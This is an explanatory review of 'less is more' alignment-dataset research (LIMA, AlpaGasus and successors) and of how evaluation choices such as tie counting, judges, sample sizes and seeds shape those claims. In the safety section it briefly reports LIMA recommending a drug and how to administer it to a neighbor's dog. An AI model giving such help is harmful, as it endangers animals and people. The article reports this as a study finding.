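# Do small curated alignment datasets suffice? How the evaluations shaped the answer

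## How is a language model turned into an assistant, and how is the result graded?

An alignment dataset is a set of examples that developers use to teach a language model to behave as an assistant, which includes answering questions, following instructions and refusing some requests. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported good results from 1,000 carefully chosen examples when other groups were training on millions. Several papers have since made similar claims, first for conversation and later for mathematical reasoning, and others have disputed them. Much of the disagreement arises because the same model can look excellent on one kind of test and ordinary on another.

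### From text predictor to assistant

In the first stage, called pretraining, developers train a language model on an enormous body of text solely to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. The resulting base model is good at continuing text, but not necessarily at answering questions.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) compared LLaMA-13B, a base model, with Vicuna-13B, which is LLaMA-13B after further training on conversations. They asked both models a multiple-choice question about what happens to the money supply if the Federal Reserve buys bonds, and told them to output only the answer. Vicuna-13B picked option (A), but LLaMA-13B wrote a full sentence. The researchers then asked for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA-13B produced three nearly identical lines about increasing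 the money supply, while Vicuna-13B gave three usable examples, on interest rates, inflation and employment. Both models went through the same pretraining, so the difference must come from the training that followed.

Post-training comes next. Its purpose, according to *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024), is to turn a text-completion model into a useful assistant, typically in two stages.

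In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on prompts paired with the responses it should give. It still learns to predict the next word, but now the words are those of a good response. Zhou and colleagues took some of their training items from the how-to site wikiHow. The prompt is an article's title, such as "How to cook an omelette?", and the response is the article's body, lightly edited to open with "The following answer" instead of "This article". Such an item contains both facts about omelettes and an example of a complete, orderly and relevant reply. Much of the dispute over small datasets is about how much a model learns from each.

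The second stage uses preference data, in which each item is a prompt with two responses and a label for the better one. The exchange about the Federal Reserve could be one such item. The prompt would be the conversation up to the request for three examples, the "chosen" response would be Vicuna's, and the "rejected" response would be LLaMA's. A person or a strong language model can provide the label, which records only which response was preferred and doesn't include a reason or a correct answer.

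There are two common ways to train on such pairs, and Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, set out the mathematics of both. A reward model learns to give any single response a numerical score, such that chosen responses score higher than rejected ones, and developers then train the assistant to produce responses that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate scorer and adjusts the language model itself to increase

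$$\log \frac{\pi(\text{chosen})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{chosen})} - \log \frac{\pi(\text{rejected})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{rejected})},$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to a response and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that a frozen copy from before this stage assigns to it.

### Preference tests

Many requests to an assistant, such as one for a travel blog post about Hawaii, have no single right answer. Evaluators therefore usually give two models the same prompts and have a judge pick the better response to each. For LIMA, the judges were crowd workers, who could also answer that neither response was significantly better.

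Human judges are slow and expensive, so many papers use a model judge, a language model that reads the prompt and both responses and picks the better one. Zheng and colleagues also describe a variant in which the judge grades one response at a time. A reward model can also serve as the judge. As *JudgeBench* (2024) explains, it scores each response independently, and the response with the higher score wins.

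Three tests of this family recur in the literature on small datasets:

- AlpacaEval has 805 instructions typical of what users typed into an early chatbot demo. A GPT-4 Turbo judge compares each response with one from a fixed baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo, according to Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*.
- MT-Bench, from Zheng and colleagues, has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories. GPT-4 usually grades each turn out of 10, and the score is the average of the 160 grades.
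- Arena-Hard, which Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built from real users' prompts, has 500 difficult ones. The judge rates each response against a baseline model's on a five-point scale, once in each order.

### What a win rate counts

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard report a win rate, which sounds self-explanatory until ties come in. Suppose the model under test has $W$ wins, $T$ ties and $L$ losses against its opponent. Then

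$$\text{win rate} = 100 \times \frac{W + cT}{W + T + L},$$

where $c$ is the credit for a tie. Some papers set $c$ to 0, some to ½, some to 1. Others throw the ties out altogether and report $100 \times W/(W+L)$.

The choice matters. For example, model A might beat model B on 60 of 200 prompts, tie on 60 and lose on 80.

| Treatment of ties | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wins only ($c = 0$) | 30% | 40% |
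| Ties count half ($c = ½$) | 45% | 55% |
| Ties dropped | 43% | 57% |
| Wins or ties ($c = 1$) | 60% | 70% |

A is the weaker model by any reading of the counts, but a paper about A could still truthfully say in its abstract that A was "as good or better" on 60% of prompts. The top and bottom rows always differ by the share of ties, which is 30 points here. If two models tied on every prompt, each would score 0% under the wins-only rule and 100% under the wins-or-ties rule. Most readers assume that a model scores above 50% if and only if it wins more often than it loses. This is always true only for the two middle rows. Under the wins-only rule, for example, B scores 40% although it won more often than it lost.

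All of these conventions are in use. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), which compares AI research agents, counts a tie as a win for neither side. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) gives half a point for a tie, and *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) splits each tie equally between the two models before ranking them. Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models, has handled ties in the same way, according to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024). The LIMA headline used the most generous rule, counting ties in LIMA's favor. Zhou and colleagues reported that LIMA's responses were "equivalent or strictly preferred" to those of Google's Bard in 58% of cases. Bard won the other 42%, but readers cannot tell from the 58% alone whether LIMA won more often than it lost.

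The number of ties also depends on procedure. Model judges tend to favor a response because of its position, often the first, so Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison twice with the order swapped, counted a win only if the same response won both times, and called everything else a tie. In a deliberately hard trial, with pairs of answers that both came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65% of pairs. Under the swapping rule the other 35% become ties, whatever a human reader would have made of them. Ties affect the apparent quality of the judge as well. On the first turn of MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of votes when the authors left ties out, and on 66% when they counted ties and inconsistent verdicts. (Chance would give 50% and 33%.)

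AlpacaEval avoids the problem by using probabilities instead of verdicts. For each of the 805 instructions, its judge returns the probability that the tested model's response is better, and the win rate is the average of those probabilities times 100. An undecided judge contributes one half, much like half credit. Dubois and colleagues point out that a model compared with itself therefore gets exactly 50%, and that swapping the two models turns a score of $x$ into $100 - x$. The same paper introduced the length-controlled win rate, a statistical estimate of what the score would be if both responses were equally long.

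A win rate also depends on the opponent. On AlpacaEval without length control, GPT-3.5 Turbo has a win rate of 9.2% against GPT-4 Turbo. A response can lose that comparison and still be adequate, and the same responses would have a much higher win rate against a weaker baseline. Win rates measured against different baselines are therefore not comparable, even if both papers treat ties identically.

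### Tests with known answers

The other family of tests needs neither an opponent nor a judge's taste. Someone has written down the correct answer, or a rule that a program can check, and the score is the percentage of items the model gets right. Four of these known-answer benchmarks come up repeatedly:

- GSM8K, from Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, has 8,500 grade-school word problems, about 1,000 of them for testing, with marks for the final number only.
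- MMLU, from Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, has 14,079 four-option test questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Guessing earns 25%.
- IFEval, from Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, has 541 prompts with 25 kinds of instruction that a program can verify, such as "write in more than 400 words".
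- AIME is a contest for strong high-school students, run by the Mathematical Association of America. MAA sets 15 questions per paper, each with a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer.

MAA set two versions of AIME in 2026, and the AIME 2026 test in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on the mathematics evaluation platform MathArena, has 30 problems. The best current models come close to full marks on contests of this level. For a small model trained on a thousand worked solutions, AIME is a much harder proposition than GSM8K, where one problem asks how many cookies each of 16 people gets if Beth bakes four batches of two dozen. (Six.)

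Even when the answers are known, benchmark designers must choose how to score responses. Cobbe and colleagues note that some solutions reach the right number through faulty reasoning, and grading only the final answer misses this. IFEval checks only the form of a response. One of its prompts asks who built the first artificial ice rink, in fewer than 487 words, and the program counts the words without checking the name. The score also depends on what counts as an item. GPT-4 scored 77% on IFEval when a prompt passed only if the response met every instruction in it, and 84% when each instruction counted separately.

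Researchers keep both families of tests because each misses things the other detects. Zheng and colleagues found that the base model LLaMA-13B scored 47.0% on MMLU, and Alpaca-13B, the same model after SFT, scored 48.1%. On MT-Bench the two scored 2.6 and 4.5 out of 10. Post-training had plainly changed the model in a way that its users would notice, but its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, barely moved. Preference tests that use a model as the judge have other weaknesses, which Feuer and colleagues list. The judge is an opaque model rather than a fixed formula, and it has no verified truth to check against. Somebody has to choose the baseline and the judging instructions. Because each judgment costs money, the tests spread few questions over very many topics.

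### Evaluation artifacts

An evaluation artifact is an apparent result caused by how a model was tested rather than by the ability the test is meant to measure. For example, if a judge tends to favor the response it reads first, and a researcher always puts the new model's response first, the new model can win without being better. Repeating the test exactly won't expose the problem, because the order will still favor the new model. If the researcher swaps the order, a lead that came only from position will disappear. An artifact can also hide a real difference between models.

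Four problems could distort the results behind claims about small datasets. Judges may reward style, giving a high score to a model that has learned to sound like a good assistant without being one. Test sets may be small or narrow, so the results may reflect luck or miss abilities that nobody tested. Baselines may be missing. Researchers who select the "best" 5% of a dataset need to compare it with a random 5%, because the result may be due to the subset's size or the base model rather than the selection. Finally, training settings may be arbitrary. Researchers have to decide how many times the model goes through the data, how large each adjustment is and which saved version to test, and settings that suit a thousand examples may not suit fifty thousand.

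## What did the "less is more" papers claim, and on what tests?

The slogan comes from LIMA, short for "Less Is More for Alignment", which Zhou and colleagues, most of them at Meta AI, released in May 2023. They wanted to measure how much of an assistant's quality comes from pretraining and how much from later training. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining" and that alignment only teaches it which format to use with people. If so, they reasoned, a rather small set of examples should be enough to turn a good base model into a good assistant.

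They built LIMA to test that corollary. Success would fit the hypothesis but not prove it, because a small dataset might also teach a model something new. Other researchers have since tried to test the hypothesis more directly.

### The thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues took 400 examples from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, half from those on science and technology and half from others, such as cooking and travel. Another 200 came from wikiHow, and 150 from a Reddit forum where people write stories based on a given premise. Fifty came from Super-Natural Instructions, an existing collection of language tasks such as summarizing and paraphrasing. The researchers wrote the remaining 200 themselves. The whole set has about 750,000 tokens, nearly half of them in the long wikiHow articles.

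Some of the curation was automatic. On Stack Exchange, the researchers took highly rated questions and kept the top answer only if it scored at least 10, was between 1,200 and 4,096 characters long, did not use "I" or "my", and did not refer to other answers. They chose Reddit examples by hand because the most popular comments there are often jokes. In the answers they wrote themselves, they kept to one tone and often acknowledged the question before answering it. The prompts therefore vary widely while the responses share a style, which makes sense if the purpose of training is to teach a format.

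The base model was LLaMA with 65 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Training consisted of SFT alone, with no preference data.

### Five rivals and 300 prompts

One of the five comparison models, Alpaca 65B, was the same base model trained on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 examples from Stanford University. The others were commercial systems: OpenAI's DaVinci003 and GPT-4, Google's Bard, and Anthropic's Claude. Each model gave one response to each of 300 test prompts. Seventy of these came from Reddit, and the researchers wrote the other 230.

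Besides the 58% against Bard, Zhou and colleagues report 43% against GPT-4 and 65% against DaVinci003 in the abstract, again with ties counted in LIMA's favor. They kept the same figures in the NeurIPS version. A critical forum post, *MetaAI: less is less for alignment*, lists the shares of wins and losses from the paper's chart, and the other columns below are calculated from those shares.

| Rival | LIMA better | Neither | Rival better | LIMA's wins or ties | LIMA's win rate, ties count half |
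|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% | 74% | 64% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% | 65% | 55% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% | 58% | 46% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% | 46% | 35% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% | 43% | 31% |

GPT-4 won more than three times as often as LIMA did, and Bard also beat LIMA more often than it lost. But LIMA beat Alpaca 65B two to one with about a fiftieth of the data, a striking result in 2023. Its lead over DaVinci003 was nine points, or about 27 prompts, which is small enough for the confidence interval to matter.

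Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-4 as judge and saw largely the same trends. GPT-4 preferred LIMA's response to its own on 19% of prompts. To check the judges, they compared pairs of judges' labels on 50 items, giving one point for agreement and half a point if only one judge called a tie. Pairs of human annotators scored 78% to 82%, and GPT-4 paired with humans scored 78% or 79%. This scoring is lenient, since an annotator who called every item a tie would score a little over 60% at the tie rate in the table.

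The researchers also graded 50 of LIMA's responses without comparing them with another model's. They rated 25 as excellent, 19 as a pass and 6 as a fail. The training set had an example in a related format for 43 of the 50 prompts. To test LIMA on less familiar requests, the researchers added 13 more prompts to the 7 that had no such example. Of these 20 responses, 9 were excellent, 7 passed and 4 failed. Zhou and colleagues took this as a sign that LIMA generalizes well, but noted that the sample was small.

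### Who wrote the test, and who chose the model

The researchers split into two groups to write prompts by hand. Group A wrote 200 training prompts and 50 development prompts, and Group B wrote 230 test prompts. The split was meant to keep the test independent of the training data. But Zhou and colleagues concede in a footnote that the groups had "significant contact" beforehand and that the data show some of their shared assumptions. LIMA's training prompts may therefore resemble the test prompts more closely than a stranger's questions would, which would give LIMA an advantage that none of its rivals had.

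The choice of checkpoint (a saved version of the model from some point in training) also depended on the researchers' judgment. Developers often pick the checkpoint that best predicts held-out text, but LIMA's predictions got worse during training while ChatGPT's grades for its responses improved. The researchers instead used the 50 development prompts from Group A to pick a checkpoint by hand from between the 5th and 10th passes through the data. This was sensible, but other researchers can't repeat the choice exactly, and the final model partly reflects the original researchers' taste.

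### Does quantity matter?

The evidence that more data doesn't help comes from a much smaller model than LIMA. Zhou and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models on samples of increasing size from Stack Exchange alone, the largest 16 times the smallest. They generated five responses to each test prompt, and GPT-3.5 Turbo graded the helpfulness of each from 1 to 6. The average grade stayed roughly level as the amount of training data grew.

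A larger sample from one source mostly adds more of the same kind of prompt. Zhou and colleagues were right to conclude only that quantity *alone* may not help unless the prompts also become more diverse, which is a weaker claim than the one in their title.

The grading scale is also a problem. A response that is clear, complete, detailed and insightful but poorly organized earns a 5. To earn a 6, it must use headings, bullet points or numbered lists. None of the six grade descriptions mentions accuracy, so if the larger training sets had made the model correct more often, the grades could easily have failed to reflect it.

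Two companion experiments used the same grader and trained each model on 2,000 examples, because the small model was less stable with 1,000. Models trained on filtered Stack Exchange data scored half a point higher than those trained on unfiltered data, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to quality. But the filter had also removed short answers and answers in the first person, so length and style may account for some of the gap. Training on Stack Exchange also led to higher scores than training on wikiHow, whose prompts are all "how to" questions. Zhou and colleagues read this as a benefit of diversity, but acknowledge that the two sources may differ in other ways.

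At LIMA's full size, the only evidence on quantity is its win over Alpaca 65B. The two training sets differ in size, prompts, and who wrote the responses, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

### Safety and conversation

Only 13 of the training examples showed the assistant declining all or part of a harmful request. The researchers tested LIMA on 30 sensitive prompts and judged 80% of the responses safe. Ten of the prompts had malicious intent, and LIMA responded safely to 6 of those. It refused to give out a celebrity's address, for example, but when a user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbor's barking dog, it recommended a drug and explained how to give it. The researchers found that LIMA was more likely to fail when the bad intent was implicit. They report no results for the rival models on these prompts, so the results don't show whether 80% was good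 or bad for the time.

LIMA was trained only on single exchanges. In 10 live conversations, it stayed surprisingly coherent at first and referred back to earlier turns, but in 6 of them it failed to follow a request within three exchanges. The researchers then added 30 dialogues to the training set and retrained the model from the start. Failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46, and the share of excellent responses rose from 45% to 76%. An early version also struggled with requests that specified the structure of the answer, and adding six examples greatly improved it. It could then write a marketing plan under the headings the user asked for, although no training example was a marketing plan.

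Zhou and colleagues see the dialogue result as support for their hypothesis, since 30 examples seem too few to teach conversation from scratch. That inference is fair, but 10 conversations that the researchers graded themselves are weak evidence for it. The result also shows that the original thousand examples were not enough for an ordinary chatbot, and that someone had to notice what was missing and write examples of it.

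The LIMA paper acknowledges two limitations. Writing the training examples takes a lot of mental effort and is hard to scale up, and the model is less robust than a commercial product because an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt can often produce a weak response.

### "Less is less"

The forum post with the win and loss shares bluntly attacks the paper for merging ties with wins, since a tie meant only that neither response was *significantly* better. It also complains that the researchers ran no standard benchmarks, and that they tested safety largely on prompts they had written themselves, without trying the same prompts on Bard, Claude or GPT-4. It further objects that developers use human feedback largely to make bad responses rare. A chatbot that gives slightly better answers but abuses its user a tenth of the time is worse overall, yet it could still rank first in a preference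 test.

Some readers defended the paper in the comments. One thought human evaluation was generally better than most benchmarks, which can leak into training data or contain badly designed questions. The same reader added that any model compared with GPT-4 was competing with the best model available. Another pointed out that tests such as MMLU measure capabilities that alignment training is unlikely to improve.

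The complaint about ties is plainly right, and so is the one about safety, where the missing comparison would have been easy to run. On benchmarks, both sides are partly right. A high MMLU score wouldn't show that LIMA was a good assistant. But a reader who wants to know whether a thousand examples can *replace* fifty thousand also needs to know whether anything gets lost, and a preference test on open-ended prompts is a poor way to find out.

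### AlpaGasus and the automatic filter

LIMA relied on careful human work, whereas *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) used a model to select examples. It started from the Alpaca dataset, which has 52,002 examples with responses written by DaVinci003. Some of the responses are very poor. One example asks for a company logo and gets a placeholder meaning "no output". Another asks whether a banana is animal or vegetable, and the response begins with "Animal" before calling it a vegetable.

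ChatGPT rated the accuracy of every response from 0 to 5 and gave both of these a 2. Chen and colleagues kept the examples rated at least 4.5, which left 9,229, or just under 18%. They trained LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on this subset, using Alpaca's settings, and compared them with models trained on the full dataset.

Their test prompts came from four earlier projects: Vicuna (80 prompts), Koala (180), WizardLM (218) and Self-Instruct (252), for a total of 730. GPT-4 read both responses and scored each from 1 to 10, then did so again with the order reversed. Two wins, or a win and a draw, counted as a win, and a win and a loss counted as a tie. With $W$ wins and $L$ losses on $N$ prompts, the researchers computed

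$$\text{winning score} = \frac{W-L}{N} + 1.$$

This score is twice the win rate, with the win rate written as a fraction and ties counted as half a win. A score of 1 means the models did equally well, and 1.10 corresponds to a win rate of 55%.

*A Survey on Data Selection for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives AlpaGasus an overall score of 1.066 for the smaller model and 1.074 for the larger. The smaller model thus had 48 more wins than losses on 730 prompts, a win rate of about 53%. Chen and colleagues call the improvement significant, but the margin is modest, and 17 of those 48 net wins came from the 80 Vicuna prompts. AlpaGasus did better in a human study, in which three people compared the larger models on 160 prompts. By majority vote it won 63, tied 64 and lost 33, a win rate of 59% counting ties as half a win.

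Unlike Zhou and colleagues, Chen and colleagues also ran four benchmarks with known answers. AlpaGasus scored higher on reasoning, reading comprehension and coding, though never by more than a point. On the fourth, MMLU, its score fell by more, from 40.9% to 38.8% for the smaller model and from 47.9% to 46.1% for the larger. A model trained on 9,000 randomly chosen examples did worse than AlpaGasus on all four benchmarks and in GPT-4's judgment.

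The researchers' other experiments showed that more data still helped, as long as it passed the filter. When they trained on 3,000, 6,000 and all 9,000 of the selected examples, the largest set produced the best model on every test set, and matching the original Alpaca took about 6,000. The filter removed 88% of the examples that mentioned common programming languages, compared with 82% of the data overall, and the researchers blame this for AlpaGasus's comparatively weak coding on the WizardLM prompts.

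The practical gain was clear enough. Training the smaller model took 14 minutes instead of 80, and cost an estimated $4.78 instead of $27.31.

### How the evidence became a template

A month after AlpaGasus, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proposed another filter in *From Quantity to Quality*. The filter compares how well a model predicts a response with and without the instruction, and favors examples where the instruction helps little. They reused AlpaGasus's four test sets and added LIMA's 300 prompts, for 1,030 in all. The prompts that Group B had written for one experiment thus became part of a standard test.

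GPT-4 rated a model trained on 5% of Alpaca above one trained on all of it. Human judges also favored the 5% model on a sample of 100 prompts, with 49 wins, 25 ties and 26 losses. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, which then compared models with DaVinci003, was 34.7%, against 26.5% for the full-data model. Its MMLU score was lower, at 36.5% against 41.7%. A model trained on 10% of the WizardLM data had nearly the same AlpacaEval win rate as one trained on all of it, but scored almost five points lower on MMLU.

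*MoDS* (Du, Zong and Zhang, 2023) copied its test sets, double scoring and winning score from earlier papers, which it cites. It reports that 1,000 selected examples beat all of Alpaca, and that 4,000 beat a mixture of 214,526. All its results are judged comparisons, with no known-answer benchmark. It also retested the 5% subset from Li and colleagues on LLaMA 2, a newer base model. According to Wang and colleagues, the subset's winning score against full Alpaca was 1.43 on LLaMA 2, compared with 1.04 on the original LLaMA. The winning score evidently depends on much more than the quality of the selected data.

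Later papers still use this template. In *RICo* (2025), GPT-4 again scores responses from 1 to 10 in both orders on the same five test sets. *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2026) uses only the 298 WizardLM and Vicuna prompts and calls this common practice, but it also includes random subsets and five human annotators. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, Han and Huang (2026) kept the five sets and the winning score, with GPT-4.1-mini as judge. They compared their 10% subsets with the full data and four other selection methods, but not with random selection.

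Han and Huang added a range of benchmarks with known answers, and their results are more mixed than the early ones. On MMLU, models trained on their subsets beat models trained on the full data in all four combinations of base model and dataset. On GSM8K, the subset models did better when the data came from Alpaca-GPT4, a version of Alpaca with responses by GPT-4, and did worse when it came from WizardLM.

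Other researchers departed from the template early on. Jha et al. (2023), in *LIMIT*, trained models on 1,000 to 60,000 examples and found 1,000 to 6,000 sufficient for good performance on both traditional benchmarks and model-judged tests. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *Long Is More for Alignment*, tried the crudest filter imaginable and kept the 1,000 examples with the longest responses. GPT-4 and PaLM-2, a Google model, consistently preferred the resulting models to those trained on LIMA's or AlpaGasus's data. Either long responses really are good training data or the judges like length, and a preference test alone can't separate the two. By 2025, when LIMO and s1 extended the small-data claim to mathematical reasoning, the main claims about general assistants were these:

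| Source | Claim | Training data | Test | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | LIMA equals or beats GPT-4 in 43% of cases | 1,000 curated examples | 300 prompts, 230 by the researchers | Crowd workers, with GPT-4 as a check |
| Zhou and colleagues | More data from one source doesn't help | Stack Exchange samples, up to a 16-fold increase | Same 300 prompts, 7-billion-parameter model | GPT-3.5 Turbo, grades from 1 to 6 |
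| Zhou and colleagues | LIMA responds safely to 80% of sensitive prompts | 13 safety examples among the 1,000 | 30 prompts | The researchers |
| Zhou and colleagues | A few dialogues greatly improve conversation | 30 dialogues added to the 1,000 | 10 live conversations | The researchers |
| Chen and colleagues | A filtered subset beats full Alpaca | 9,229 of 52,002 | 730 prompts; 160 for the human study; four benchmarks | GPT-4; three people; known answers |
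| Li and colleagues | 5% of the data beats full Alpaca | About 2,600 of 52,002 | 1,030 prompts; 100 for the human study; AlpacaEval and four benchmarks | GPT-4; three people; known answers |
| Du and colleagues | A small subset beats a large mixture | 4,000 of 214,526 | 1,030 prompts | ChatGPT and GPT-4 |
| Jha et al. | A few thousand examples suffice on both kinds of test | 1,000 to 6,000, from a range up to 60,000 | Traditional benchmarks and open-ended prompts | Known answers; a model |
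| Zhao and colleagues | The longest responses beat careful selection | 1,000 | Judged comparisons | GPT-4 and PaLM-2 |

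## How much can a few hundred prompts and one training run show?

LIMA's responses were as good as GPT-4's or better on 43% of 300 prompts. Another 300 prompts of the same kind would have given a slightly different figure, and there is a simple way to estimate how different. If a share $p$ comes from $n$ independent prompts, its standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed share. If researchers repeated the test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share. For LIMA against GPT-4, the margin is

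$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.43 \times 0.57}{300}} \approx 0.056,$$

or 5.6 points either way, so the interval runs from about 37% to 49%. Halving the margin would take four times as many prompts.

The formula relies on an approximation that breaks down on small tests, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, explain. If a model gets every item right, the standard error is zero, as if no doubt remained. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is

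$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, which gives a Wilson interval of about 63% to 90%. It responded safely to 6 of 10 malicious prompts, which gives an interval of 31% to 83%, too wide to show much about how LIMA would respond to malicious requests in general.

To find out which of two models is better, it helps to look at the lead, meaning the share of prompts won minus the share lost. Both models answer the same prompts, so the right calculation uses the difference on each prompt. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this paired method because it usually gives a smaller error than treating the two models' scores as unrelated. With a win share $w$ and a loss share $l$, the standard error of the lead is

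$$\sqrt{\frac{w + l - (w-l)^2}{n}}.$$

The margin of error is 9 or 10 points for each of LIMA's five rivals. LIMA's 27-point lead over Alpaca 65B and its deficits of 30 points to Claude and 39 to GPT-4 are well beyond that margin, but its nine-point lead over DaVinci003 and nine-point deficit to Bard could be luck. The smaller AlpaGasus model led full Alpaca by 6.6 points on 730 prompts. That result is borderline, because the margin of error would be 7.2 points with no ties and 6.3 if a quarter of the prompts were ties.

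All these calculations treat the prompts as a random sample, but the researchers who wrote most of LIMA's test prompts drew on their own interests or their friends'. The intervals therefore apply to further prompts from similar people, and the public may ask for quite different things.

### Another judge, another training run

The formula also estimates only what would happen if the same model answered new prompts and the same judge graded them. It accounts for random inconsistency in the judge, because that adds to the scatter from prompt to prompt, but it leaves out the judge's taste, which can push many verdicts in one direction and won't average out with more prompts.

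In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) measured both effects by keeping 500 Arena-Hard prompts and two models' responses fixed and varying only the judging. Running GPT-4.1 again with identical instructions changed the outcome (win, loss or tie) on 21.2% of prompts, but the changes mostly canceled out, so the overall score moved by only about a point. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave almost the same overall score as GPT-4.1 but a different outcome on 38% of prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a score four points lower. When Yorke asked GPT-4.1 for only a verdict and dropped several other instructions, the score fell by four points and ties rose from 18.5% of prompts to 43.5%. Such an increase in ties would matter a great deal under LIMA's rule of counting ties as successes.

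In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a judge changed 6.4% of its verdicts when given identical inputs again, but picked the same overall winner in all ten runs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), judges repeated their own verdicts 86% of the time and matched each other's 76% of the time. Rerunning the same judge probably won't change a win rate from several hundred prompts by much, but switching judges could erase a lead of a few points.

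Training runs also vary, because fine-tuning involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, which depend on a number called the seed. Two runs that differ only in their seed produce different models. Zhou and colleagues' headline results come from a single LIMA model, so they can't show how much another run would have differed.

Training runs that differ only in their random seed can score very differently. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek and compared datasets and training recipes. They then retrained one configuration, changing only the seed. Three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a range of 7.7 points, which was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured. The usual error bar for their 1,000-item test was only 3.4 points either way. In the lowest-scoring run, the model failed to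 give its answer in the requested form on 41% of items, compared with 3% and 10% in the other two.

Three runs are very few. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimate the standard deviation between runs at 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. They calculate that reliably detecting a 3.2-point effect against that much noise would take about 40 runs of each recipe, which they didn't have the resources to do.

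In other studies, the variation between runs is sometimes small. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) covers five seeds on a range of language tasks. The standard deviation was about 4 points on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and about 0.3 on QQP, a test of whether two questions mean the same thing. The paper gives larger training datasets as one likely reason for the stable results, so training on a thousand examples may be less stable. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026), three seeds gave accuracies between 67.2% and 69.2%, although all three runs started from the same partly trained model. Five fine-tuning runs in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) also gave very similar results, even though each used a different sample of documents.

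Safety scores can also vary with the random seed. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), five versions of a small Llama model that differed only in seed had harmfulness scores ranging from 0.73 to 0.82 in the most extreme case.

Nobody can tell in advance which case applies, so researchers need to repeat their runs. If LIMA's score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, for example, the margin on its 43% would grow from 5.6 points to 8.1, and adding prompts could not bring it below 5.9. Researchers who repeat runs often repeat only some of them. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) averages three runs for its random baselines but uses a single run for every other score.

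### One thousand examples, sixteen ways to train

Changing the random seed changes the result by chance, but researchers choose the other training settings. In *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data*, Moon, Seo and Lim (2025) tested how much those choices matter. They looked at ten earlier studies that had trained Llama-2-7B on about a thousand general examples. Seven used three epochs (full passes through the data), one used eight and two used fifteen. The batch size, or the number of examples processed before each update to the model's parameters, ranged from 8 to 128. Few of the studies included a justification for these settings.

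Moon and colleagues then compared LIMA's thousand examples with the thousand longest from Alpaca, which Zhao and colleagues had found to be better. Moon and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on each dataset in 16 settings, covering every combination of two learning rates (how large each update is), two schedules for lowering that rate during training, two batch sizes and two numbers of epochs. GPT-4o compared the resulting models on prompts from Koala, MT-Bench and Self-Instruct.

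Whether the Alpaca or LIMA examples produced the better model depended on the training settings. Moon and colleagues name five settings under which a researcher could report that Alpaca's examples were better, and two under which the researcher could report that LIMA's were. With a batch size of 256 and three epochs, doubling the learning rate reversed the conclusion.

They also held the data fixed and compared training settings. The table shows some results for LIMA's data on Koala's 180 prompts. The opponent is always the same model trained with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, a batch size of 64 and 15 epochs, or about 234 updates. Each result gives wins, then losses, and leaves out ties.

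| Learning rate | Batch size | Epochs | Updates, approx. | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-5}$ | 64 | 3 | 47 | 58–112 | 89–79 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 256 | 15 | 59 | 72–101 | 93–75 |
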